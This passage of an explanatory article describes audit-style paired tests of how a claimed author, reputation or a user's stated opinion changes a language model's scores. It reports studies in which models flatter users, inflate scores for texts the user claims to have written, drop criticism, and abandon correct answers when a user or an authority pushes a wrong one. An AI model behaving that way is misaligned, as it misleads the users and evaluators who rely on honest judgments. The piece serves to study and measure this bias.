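# Paired tests of how a claimed author changes a language model's judgments

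## What is an audit study, and how can a language model be tested with one?

An audit study is an experiment that sends matched cases, alike except for one attribute, to a decision-maker and compares the responses. Social scientists use it mainly to measure discrimination. For example, a researcher might have two people of different races, with the same income and history, apply for the same flats. If landlords keep choosing the white applicant, race is the remaining explanation, because the researcher has made everything else about the two equal.

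The same design works on language models, which are programs that are trained on a very large amount of text and answer written requests. People increasingly use them as judges, to score, rank or approve a piece of work. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, reports that leading economics journals have started to run manuscripts through an AI refereeing tool before publication. Authors will want to know whether such a judge responds only to the writing or also to the name on it. To find out, a researcher can show the judge the same text twice and change only the name. If the scores differ reliably, the name caused the difference.

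### From trained testers to paper applications

The first audits of employers used people. Researchers recruited pairs of testers, one white and one Black or Hispanic, and matched them on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle. They trained each pair for several days to interview alike and then sent both to apply for the same job. The minority testers tended to do worse.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) described the weaknesses of using paired testers before replacing that method. Training cannot make two people identical, and an employer may react to a difference the researcher missed. The testers also knew the purpose of the study (in one case their training began with an introduction to employment discrimination), so a tester who expected bias could behave in a way that produced it. Because testers are expensive,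 most studies used only a few pairs, and a single badly matched pair could determine the result.

An audit that uses written applications needs no human tester. British researchers had been using written applications since about 1970, though some gave their two applicants different educational backgrounds, so the pair were not properly matched. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002, for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. For most advertisements they chose four fictitious résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, to one résumé in each pair. The others got names like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. Across the experiment, the same résumé therefore went out sometimes under one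 kind of name and sometimes under the other.

They sent 4,870 résumés, half with each kind of name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. The gap was about 4.1 points among the stronger résumés and 2.3 among the weaker ones. Statisticians call this kind of difference between two effects an interaction.

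Employers treated the two groups equally for 88% of the individual advertisements, mostly because 83% of employers called nobody. They called more of the White applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and more of the African-American applicants for 3.5%. Looking at one employer, or even ten, would not have been enough to find the bias.

The study has limits, which the paper acknowledges. A callback is only the first step towards a job. A name also only hints at race, so some employers may have missed the hint, and others may have inferred something else from the name, such as social class.

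### John T. McKay and Joan T. McKay

The closest precedent for an authorship test is the psychologist Philip Goldberg's 1968 study *Are Women Prejudiced Against Women?*, which predates the résumé study by 36 years. Goldberg took six professional articles, one each from law, city planning, linguistics, art history, dietetics and elementary-school teaching. He cut each to about 1,500 words and printed them in two sets of booklets. An article credited to John T. McKay in one set was credited to Joan T. McKay in the other. Forty female students each read one booklet, with three articles credited to men and three to women, and answered nine questions about each article and its author on a scale from 1 (highly favourable) to 5 (highly unfavourable). The instructions did not mention the authors' sex.

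Six articles and nine questions make 54 comparisons. The man did better in 44 of them and the woman in seven, with three ties. These comparisons are not independent, because the same forty readers produced all of them, and a reader who liked an article probably marked it well on most of the nine questions. When Goldberg added up the nine answers, the gap was statistically significant (larger than chance would easily produce) in only three fields. The gap was largest in law, where the average total was 21.2 for the man and 25.6 for the woman (lower is better). In art history the woman did very slightly better. Goldberg concluded that the bias held even in traditionally female fields. His figures for dietetics and teaching lean that way, but they are too weak to support the conclusion.

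Other psychologists repeated the experiment many times, with mixed results. In *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989), Janet Swim and colleagues pooled the studies and found that the average difference between ratings of men and women was negligible. It stayed negligible when they accounted for the raters' sex and the year of publication. Results still varied between studies by more than chance would explain.

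A later meta-analysis suggests that the disagreement may come partly from differences between fields. Astegiano, Sebastián-González and Castanho (2019), in *Unravelling the gender productivity gap in science*, collected 18 experimental results in which people rated the same CV or scientific work under a male or a female name. They measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings spread. Overall, the gap was 0.18 in the men's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.52, so it could well be zero. Among the six results from outside psychology, it was 0.49, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.76, though the researchers warn that six is a small number. Still, anyone who tests a language model with a handful of texts should keep in mind that earlier experiments disagreed and that an average near zero is compatible with a real bias in some settings.

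### The label effect

Some notation makes this easier to handle. A label is the words or cue that tell the judge who produced a text. Write Y_i(A) for the score that the judge gives text number i under label A, and Y_i(B) for its score under label B. The label effect for that text is

D_i = Y_i(A) − Y_i(B)

and the average label effect over n texts is

(D_1 + D_2 + … + D_n) / n.

Most judges do not return the same score every time. Researchers therefore make further independent calls with the same text and label, called repetitions, and use the mean score as Y_i.

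Here is an invented example with scores out of 10. Label A names the user as the author, and label B names a stranger.

| Text | Score under A | Score under B | Label effect D_i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay | 6.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Report | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Poem | 4.1 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | 6.2 | 6.0 | +0.2 |

The report is much better than the poem. Pairing keeps this from affecting the result, because the subtraction compares each text only with itself. The average of +0.2 is correct, but it doesn't match the difference for any of the three texts.

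In real results, too, effects in opposite directions can largely cancel out in the average. In October 2026, Popov gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon four documents and changed only the name in the filename. With "Chen" in place of "Sergey", the score rose by 0.24 points out of 10 for a sample exam answer, fell by 0.35 for an excerpt from a popular book, fell by 0.11 for a teaching assignment, and hardly changed for an article about chess. The average label effect was −0.05, which on its own would suggest that the name barely affects the model's scores.

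When the judge only approves or rejects, the same formula applies, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the résumé experiment on language models, using 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both profiles the same answer in most pairs, so D_i was zero for those pairs. In 953 pairs it approved only the candidate with the white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The difference, 510, divided by 24,024 gives an average label effect of 2.12 percentage points.

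### What the judge sees and what it returns

A test with two labels measures only the difference between their scores. If an essay gets 6.5 when labeled as the user's work and 5.5 when labeled as a stranger's, the judge may be generous to users or harsh to strangers. A blind condition, in which the judge gets no information about the author, helps distinguish these explanations. A blind score of 5.5 would suggest that the judge is generous to users.

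Including a version with no named author can reveal an effect that a comparison of two names would miss. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, review ten scientific papers. They gave the papers invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious universities. In the role of reviewer, the model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the request named any author, a drop equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate. The same papers also got lower quality scores when they were attributed to the less prestigious universities than when they were attributed to Harvard and Stanford, in all three broad fields tested.

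Hiding a paper's real authors from a model takes some care. Before Howell and colleagues reworked the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers without being told.

A test can also find no detectable label effect, as *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did for two open models. Qwen2.5-VL gave manuscripts an average of 7.43 in the blind condition, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones. Pixtral-Large gave 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

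All these judges evaluated one piece of work at a time. A judge can also rank, picking the better of two texts shown together. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judges. Asking a judge to choose between identical texts makes no sense, so the researcher uses two different texts, swaps their labels and counts how often the winner changes. Because the judge has to choose, ranking may expose a slight preference that would vanish in a rounded score, but it doesn't show whether either text is good.

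### Three causes of the same gap

A label effect is a measurement and leaves open why the score moved. Three causes matter most for authorship.

Sycophancy is a shift in a model's judgment towards what pleases the user, without evidence to justify it. In an authorship test, a sycophantic model would give a text a higher score because the user claims to have written it. Researchers use the word loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to anything from agreeing with a false claim to holding back criticism. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count. Open flattery and unwarranted praise were among the clearer cases, and an inflated score for the user's own essay is close to both.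 If the user gives the model a good reason to raise a score, raising it for that reason is not sycophancy.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own work above equally good work by others. It can arise because the judge gives higher scores to prose like its own, even without a label, or from a label effect, in which the judge gives a text more credit for carrying the judge's name, whoever wrote it. Popov measured the two separately.

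A reputation effect is a change in score that comes from the author's standing, as with the Harvard papers. It can occur without a user to please or any connection between the judge and the work. Reputation can be real evidence of quality, so such a change is not necessarily a mistake.

A single label can affect a model's judgment in several ways at once. Suppose a Harvard professor gives Anthropic's model Claude an essay and mentions having written it with Claude's help. If this raises the score by half a point, the cause could be that the user wrote the essay, that the author is at Harvard, or that Claude helped, and a researcher can't tell which from the score alone. The researcher has to vary these separately, for instance by crediting the essay to a Harvard professor who is not the user.

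### From employers to models

In some ways a language model suits this method better than an employer does. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without revealing the test, and Goldberg needed a different group of readers for each version of an article. A separate call to a model includes nothing from earlier calls unless someone supplies it. Howell and colleagues could therefore show the same model the same manuscript under every combination of name and university, 50 times each. Testing a model also avoids the problem of mismatched human testers, and it is cheap. Popov's first experiment made 10,944 calls to three models for about $36.

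Repeating a call shows more exactly how a particular model scores a particular text, just as asking one employer the same question a thousand times would show a lot about that employer, but it cannot replace testing more texts or more models. The 1,300 advertisements in the résumé study came from a wide range of employers, so the average is evidence about hiring in two cities. Popov's 10,944 calls, by contrast, went to three judges reading four texts, and Howell and colleagues collected 402,500 responses from a single model judging about ten papers.

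Audit results differ between models. Gao and colleagues ran their test on fourteen models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names, which reached 3.01 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap. A researcher who had audited only GPT-3.5-turbo, however many calls they made, would have concluded that language models discriminate in the same direction as human employers.

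## When is a score that changes with the author's name a sensible inference?

An author's name can be evidence about the text, so a label effect alone does not show that a judge is biased. Someone who knows little about tax law has good reason to trust an article on it more if a tax lawyer wrote it. The same may be true of a language model reading a proof it can only partly follow. Before calling a difference in scores between two labels a bias, a researcher needs some idea of how large the difference should be.

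### Prejudice and prediction

Economists have two main explanations for a gap like the one in the résumé study. In the 1950s Gary Becker described taste-based discrimination, in which employers dislike hiring people from some group and will give up profit to avoid it. In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described statistical discrimination, in which employers have no such dislike but can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they rely partly on what they believe about the applicant's group.

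Employers who discriminate statistically and employers with a taste for discrimination would both call back fewer applicants named Lakisha or Jamal, so the 3.2-percentage-point gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found fits both accounts. If employers knew everything relevant about the applicants, those who discriminate statistically would treat equally good applicants alike, while those with a taste for discrimination would still prefer the white applicant.

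This distinction applies even if the judge has no likes or dislikes, because it depends on why the score responds to the label. If the score rises because such authors usually write better texts, the judge is discriminating statistically. If it would rise even when the judge could assess the text perfectly, the label raises the score for reasons unrelated to quality, which is equivalent to a taste. Sycophancy and self-preference belong with taste, since neither depends on the favoured author writing better. A reputation effect could be either statistical discrimination or the equivalent of a taste.

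### How large should the gap be?

Suppose that experts' texts have an average quality of 7 out of 10 and students' texts an average of 5, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1 within each group. The judge reads a text, and it looks like a 6. That reading is the text's true quality plus a random error, which also has an SD of 1.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the best estimate of the text's true quality. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, the answer is a weighted average of the reading r and the group's average μ:

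best estimate = (1 − w) × r + w × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here σ is the SD of the noise and τ is the SD of quality within the group. When both are 1, w is one half, and the best estimate is 6.5 if an expert wrote the text and 5.5 if a student did. This one-point gap is justified even though the words are the same. If the judge reads much more accurately, so that σ is 0.2, the gap almost disappears.

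| SD of the noise | Weight on the group average | Estimate for an expert | Estimate for a student | Justified gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.80 | 5.20 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 6.20 | 5.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 6.04 | 5.96 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

The justified gap is w times the difference between the two group averages. In this simple case it doesn't depend on the reading, so a weak text and a strong one should show the same gap. The gap varies with the reading if one group is more consistent than the other. With noise of 1 and an SD of only 0.5 among the experts, the justified gap is 1.9 points for a text that reads as a 4 and 0.4 points for one that reads as a 9. A larger label effect on weak texts therefore doesn't prove favouritism.

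The noise in this example is different from the scatter between repetitions. A judge that misreads a proof the same way fifty times shows no scatter, but its reading is still wrong. To estimate the noise, a researcher has to compare blind scores with an independent measure of quality.

Audit studies are also slightly unfair because the judge can't know that the researcher assigned the labels at random. The labels carry no information about the texts within the test, but a judge that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would still show a label effect.

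### Making the text easier to check

A small addition to the formula turns the distinction into a test. Let t be the premium that a label earns regardless of quality. The gap between labels A and B is then

w × (μ_A − μ_B) + (t_A − t_B).

As the noise falls to zero, so does w, leaving only the difference in premiums. A researcher can therefore use the same pair of labels on texts that are progressively easier to check, from literary essays to short programs supplied with their test results. A justified gap should shrink as the texts get easier to check and vanish when the judge can fully verify that the work is correct. Any gap that remains at that point estimates the taste component. The texts have to be easy for this particular judge to check, since a correct proof doesn't help a model that can't follow it.

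An experiment on six older models bears on the first half of this prediction. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used about 3,000 questions with a correct answer and about 3,000 without one, such as moral dilemmas. They added a suggestion that differed from the model's original answer and attributed it to either the user or a Stanford professor. On questions with a correct answer, the suggestion was wrong. The models followed the suggestion more often on questions without a correct answer. On the other questions, they followed it more often if their original answer had been wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, from 2025, adopted the professor's wrong answer 27% of the time when its original answer had been wrong and 12% of the time when it had been right.

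Working through a problem should also make a model's own judgment less noisy. When Feng and colleagues had six models reason step by step, five became less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one attributed to a professor. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, the rate fell from 84% to 21%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, it rose from 16% to 25%.

A sensible reader would do most of this, but a flatterer might too, because a shaky answer is easier to give up for any reason. The prediction that the gap should vanish is harder to meet. With step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini came close to meeting it when users made the suggestions, following wrong ones on 1.3% of the questions it had answered correctly.

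This test does not rule out false beliefs. If a judge wrongly expects students' texts to average 3, its gap will be too large but will still shrink as the texts become easier to check.

### Comparing the gap with the authors' real work

A researcher can detect false beliefs by comparing the label effect with the true quality of each group's work. This requires texts by real experts and students, and a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as marks from several examiners who didn't know who wrote the texts. The judge first scores every text in the blind condition. The researcher then takes the texts with a blind score of about 6 and checks their quality on the independent measure.

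If the experts' texts in that set average 6.5 and the students' average 5.5, a label effect of one point is about right, and half of a two-point effect is excess. If the two groups' texts are equally good, the label adds no information beyond the text, so the justified effect is zero. The method also detects a judge whose estimates of the averages are correct but that relies on them too heavily.

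Invented authors, like those in the experiment by Howell and colleagues, make this comparison impossible. An invented author has no body of work, so the result can't show how much of the reputation effect was deserved.

### Labels that should make no difference

It is often easier to choose labels for which the justified gap is known to be zero, for example labels that carry no information about skill. Tests built on "I wrote this" rely on the judge having no information about the user or a stranger, and so no reason to expect better work from either. Uninformative labels are hard to find, because even an ordinary name can hint at age or nationality.

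Another way to test this is to hold the speaker's skill fixed and change only who is speaking. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether a claim comes from the user or an equally qualified third party, so any difference in the model's judgment must come from something else, possibly the fact that the model is serving the user.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, on multiple-choice questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Claiming to be a professor rather than a beginner changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, but "I believe" drew more agreement than "They believe". This is nearly the opposite of sensible inference, since a judge that used names as evidence would give much more weight to expertise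 than to grammar.

Some newer models behave differently. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) showed models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure". Attribution to the source raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and 79.6 in Grok-4.20, while attribution to the user changed it by −3.1 and +0.8 points, respectively. Gemini-3.1-Pro's share barely changed in either case.

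So flattery of the user can't explain the errors that GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 made after reading about a verified source. But "verified" implies that someone has checked the answer, while "pretty sure" expresses some doubt, so a reasonable reader would also trust the source more. For authorship tests, the result means that a judge can ignore the user's claims almost completely and still give a lot of weight to an impressive name.

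### Who gives the wrong answer?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what researchers call sycophancy is a general tendency to revise answers in response to whatever the prompt contains. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For their main comparisons, they took the questions each model had answered correctly and asked them again with one added sentence endorsing the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B.

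The added sentence attributed the wrong answer to different sources:

- the user ("I believe the answer is…")
- an uncredentialed third party, such as a friend
- a professor or other expert
- a textbook or other reference work
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model itself called.

The models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The user had somewhat more influence than the uncredentialed third party. This could be slight flattery, but "I asked someone else" is also a weaker endorsement than "I believe", because the user passes on the answer without vouching for it.

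In another version, the researchers stated how often an independent source had been right: 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often as its accuracy rose, as they should. To estimate how much weight its endorsement deserves, suppose a question has ten options and the source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong ones. An endorsement from a source with 90% accuracy then multiplies the odds of the endorsed answer, relative to any rival, by 0.9 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 9), or 81. At 50% accuracy the multiplier is 9, and at 20% it is 2.25. A model that gives its own answer an 80% chance and the endorsed one 5%, or odds of 16 to 1, should therefore switch only if the source is 90% accurate. Adopting a false answer can thus be the right decision given the information available to the model. The real multipliers are probably lower, because a source's mistakes would tend to fall on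 the same tempting option that the researchers picked.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers depended on who would see them. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and in both cases that only correctness counted. The user's wrong belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models could use the information about who would see the answer. This is evidence against a strategy of pleasing the user when doing so is advantageous. It is weaker evidence against sycophancy in general, because a habit of agreement learned in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

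Resistance to users went together with resistance to good evidence, which is a problem for anyone hoping to train sycophancy away. In a mixed set, where half the suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 passed up many corrections it should have taken, although it looks like much the better judge on the user's suggestions alone. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources.

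A model's tendencies to give way to users and to follow reliable sources may depend partly on the same weights (the numbers it learns in training). In two small open models, the researchers set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported giving way to users. The models then also responded less to reliable sources, even when the source was right. But Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that a model can have one tendency without the other, since GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 ignored the user and followed the source.

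Shapira and colleagues' argument concerns factual questions. They found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism drives overly positive feedback on a user's own work, which is closer to what an authorship test measures. Their argument makes it more plausible that a label effect has an innocent explanation, but it doesn't show that an inflated essay score has one.

### Measuring the distance from Bayes' rule

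If an ideal judge follows Bayes' rule, one could define sycophancy as the part of a shift in judgment that the rule doesn't justify. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) do this in two ways in *BASIL*, using forecasts of how conversations will end and judgments of what is moral or culturally acceptable.

Their simpler measure compares three prompts: one with no opinion, one in which a named third person believes that some outcome will occur, and one in which the user believes it. The third person's opinion controls for whatever information an opinion carries. If GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, had started at 50%, the third person's belief would have moved it to about 58%, and attributing the belief to the user instead would have added slightly less than two points. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from the same year, hardly responded to the third person's belief, but the user's would have moved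 it from 50% to about 76%. By this measure, nearly all of Llama's shift was sycophantic, compared with about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's.

The other measure compares the model with its own stated beliefs. The researchers ask for the probability of an outcome X before any evidence, and for the probability of seeing some evidence E if X is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then fixes what the model should believe after seeing E:

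P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)].

Suppose a model gives X a 50% probability, then sees evidence it considers twice as likely if X is true as if X is false. It should end up at 67%. If it answers 80% instead, and then 90% once the user claims to believe X, the user has pushed it further from 67%. If it had answered 55%, the same 10-point push would have moved it closer, to 65%, but still without a good reason.

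In the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, the user's opinion increased the error where the model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it where the model had underreacted, so the average error barely changed. The increase is partly true by definition, because Atwell and colleagues looked at cases where the estimate rose, and raising an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. The Bayesian target also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, which is too strict if the user might know something relevant.

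A model can shift its judgment in the right direction but by too much. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave a language model advice of known accuracy and compared the change in its confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. The model's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the observer's after advice that contradicted its answer, and 1.095 times as much after advice that supported it.

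Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, instead try to remove the evidence altogether. They wrote more than 11,000 prompts about 349 claims, varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim, and screened out prompts that offered new evidence. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief on the user's apparent belief, multiplied by 100. Both beliefs are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. In ordinary conversation, scores for the flagship models of August 2026 ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A score of 28 implies that when a user goes from 50% to 90% confidence, a model starting at 50% moves to about 65%.

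Botas and colleagues warn that a model can score near zero, the best result, because its beliefs are unreasonably rigid. The same concern applies to Gemini-3.1-Pro's insensitivity to verified sources. To distinguish good judgment from rigidity, a test needs some cases in which the model should change its answer.

### When the instruction is to judge the text alone

So far the aim has been to estimate quality as accurately as possible, but people often want a judge to assess only what is on the page, as when a teacher marks essays or an editor runs a blind review. A judge told to assess the text alone breaks that instruction by changing the score with the name, even when the inference from the name is accurate.

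In the worked example, that inference misjudges some people. With noise of 1, students whose texts have a true quality of 6 get an average estimate of 5.5, while experts whose texts are equally good get 6.5. The estimates are right on average for students as a whole, but good students lose marks because other students write worse.

An accurate inference can also cause errors later on. Suppose a judge gives a text 5.5 after allowing for the author being a student. If an editor who also knows this assumes the score reflects only the text and makes the same allowance, the estimate drops to 5.25 because the author's name has been counted twice. If the judge had instead reported 6, its score for the text alone, the editor would have reached the correct estimate of 5.5.

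When a paper reports an experiment that the judge can't rerun, the author's record is relevant to whether the result is true. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a model should give to claimed expertise, which they think depends on the role people want it to play and on the stakes. But if the instruction clearly tells the judge to ignore the author, the name should make no difference to the score, however noisy the judge's reading is. A reliable label effect is then enough to show that the judge didn't follow the instruction, even if the researcher doesn't know how good experts and students really are.

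## How can a test isolate flattery of the user?

If "I wrote this" raises a score, the judge may be flattering the user. It may also score any text with a known author more leniently, or agree with an implied opinion, since people who show their own work usually hope it is good. A test of flattery has to separately vary whether the text has a known author, whether that author is the user, and what opinion the user implies.

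### "I wrote this" and "I really like this"

The best-known early test varied the user's claim of authorship and the user's stated opinion of the text, but never both at once. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B to comment on 300 arguments, 400 poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Language models had written the arguments and poems, with instructions to include a serious logical error in each argument.

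Each assistant first commented on a text without knowing anything about the user's view of it. The researchers then repeated the request with one added sentence: "I really like the poem", "I wrote the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or "I did not write the poem" (or the same for a solution or an argument). GPT-4 read the new comment next to the original one and picked the more positive. The feedback positivity of a sentence s is

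number of texts whose comment is more positive with s than without it ÷ number of texts.

A sentence that makes no difference should score about 50%, because two comments on the same text differ a little by chance. To get a single number, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the positivity of the unfavourable sentences from that of the favourable ones and averaged the difference over the three kinds of text.

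The assistants were frequently more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. One argument said that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. Claude 2 called the argument strong when the user liked it, but told a user who disliked it that the premise was false, even though the premise is true. The user's opinion changed the model's claims about physics as well as its tone.

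Feedback positivity measures how often comments become more positive, but not by how much. An assistant whose comments become more positive for nine poems in ten scores 90%, whether the change is slight or large.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini. They used GPT-4o to compare the comments, showed it each pair in both orders and left out ties. They also tried a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) that put accuracy and independent judgment ahead of agreement.

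| Added sentence | Positivity, no special instructions | Positivity, accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I really like…" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote…" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write…" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike…" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Without special instructions, the results for the two opinions differ by 92.5 points, and those for the two ownership claims differ by 33.9. GPT-5.4-mini's feedback therefore responded to ownership, but much more consistently to the user's opinion of the work. The accuracy prompt removed much of the extra praise for texts the user liked, but did little to reduce the extra criticism of texts the user disliked, which is just as much a failure of independent judgment.

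GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and the evidence for the largest current models comes from tests of sycophancy in general. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with several exchanges, and found rates of sycophantic behaviour from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, up to September 2026. Each model, on average, agreed with users and flattered them, with no trend towards more sycophancy over time. At least some of these models probably favour the user's own writing, but neither paper measures this.

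### Whose idea, and whose side?

Duffy's Syco-bench compares the user with another person, which is closer to what an authorship test needs. It has four tests:

- **Attribution bias** measures how much the model favours an idea attributed to the user over one attributed to someone else.
- **Picking sides** measures how much the model sides with the user against a friend in an argument.
- **Mirroring** measures how much the model's position moves with the user's.
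- **Delusion acceptance** measures how far the model plays along with delusional statements.

The attribution score is a label effect, with the user as label A and someone else as label B. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) explains that a positive score means the model is more likely to agree with an idea when it is attributed to the user than when it is attributed to someone else, and a larger mirroring score means its answers change more with the user's position. A side-picking score increases the more the model backs the user.

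A model is not at fault for siding with a user who is right, so a test of which side it picks should also run each dispute with the roles exchanged. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans and child custody. The versions of each dispute differ only in the order of the two sides and in which side is the user's. A model that judges only the content gives equal verdicts under both framings, so when one set of verdicts is plotted against the other, the points fall on a straight line. Points off that line show a bias for or against the user.

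Naveed and Fain used a similar check on 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.4-mini read each conflict once from each side. In 24.6% of cases it told both parties that they were not in the wrong. A few of these paired verdicts may be fair, since some quarrels are nobody's fault.

Some comparisons of "you" with "someone else" also change what the model is asked to do. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum, first as a third party's story and then as the user's own. Among posts whose narrator a model had faulted in the third-party version, GPT-5 dropped the criticism in the user's version 40.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 46.3%. Shifts towards criticism were rare. But the third-party version also asked the model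 to comment on the narrator's actions, whereas the user's version contained only the post. The models may have left out criticism because nobody asked for it, so these figures probably overstate the effect of the story being the user's own.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues kept the request the same and added only a description of the user's recent mood. Mentioning loneliness raised the rate of dropped criticism by 12.9 percentage points on average, and mentioning joy raised it by 7.8. Since even joy had an effect, part of the increase may come from any mention of the user's feelings. Testing an added sentence about something unemotional would help settle this.

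The results of Syco-bench's four tests are only weakly related across models. *PARROT* (2025) puts the correlations below 0.3, where 1 would mean that the scores on two tests rise together perfectly. Whether a model plays along with delusions is therefore a poor predictor of whether it favours the user's ideas. According to the benchmark's page, the tests may capture separate behaviours, or some of them may not measure sycophancy very well. Chance may also contribute. With 20 models, for example, a measured correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.66.

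Some independent evidence suggests that giving in on facts and flattering a user's work are separate behaviours. Naveed and Fain also gave GPT-5.4-mini a prompt that told it to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the model's final accuracy fell to 8.7%, from 59.6% without the prompt. Yet the prompt did not make its feedback more responsive to "I really like" (90.4% with the prompt, 94.7% without). How well a model sticks to correct answers is therefore a poor predictor of how it will judge a user's essay, so researchers interested in essay feedback need to test it directly.

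### Who does the judge think wrote an unlabelled text?

The blind condition, which leaves out the author's name, may not be a neutral baseline. Someone who pastes in an essay and asks for a score has often written it. If the judge scores an unattributed essay as if the user wrote it, the blind score already includes any bias in the user's favour.

Suppose a judge gives an essay 7.0 with the label "I wrote this", 6.4 with "A colleague wrote this" and 6.8 with no label. Using the unlabelled score as the baseline suggests a bonus of 0.2 for the user and a penalty of 0.4 for the colleague. But if the judge assumed that the user wrote the unlabelled essay, the colleague's score is a better baseline, and the user's bonus is 0.6.

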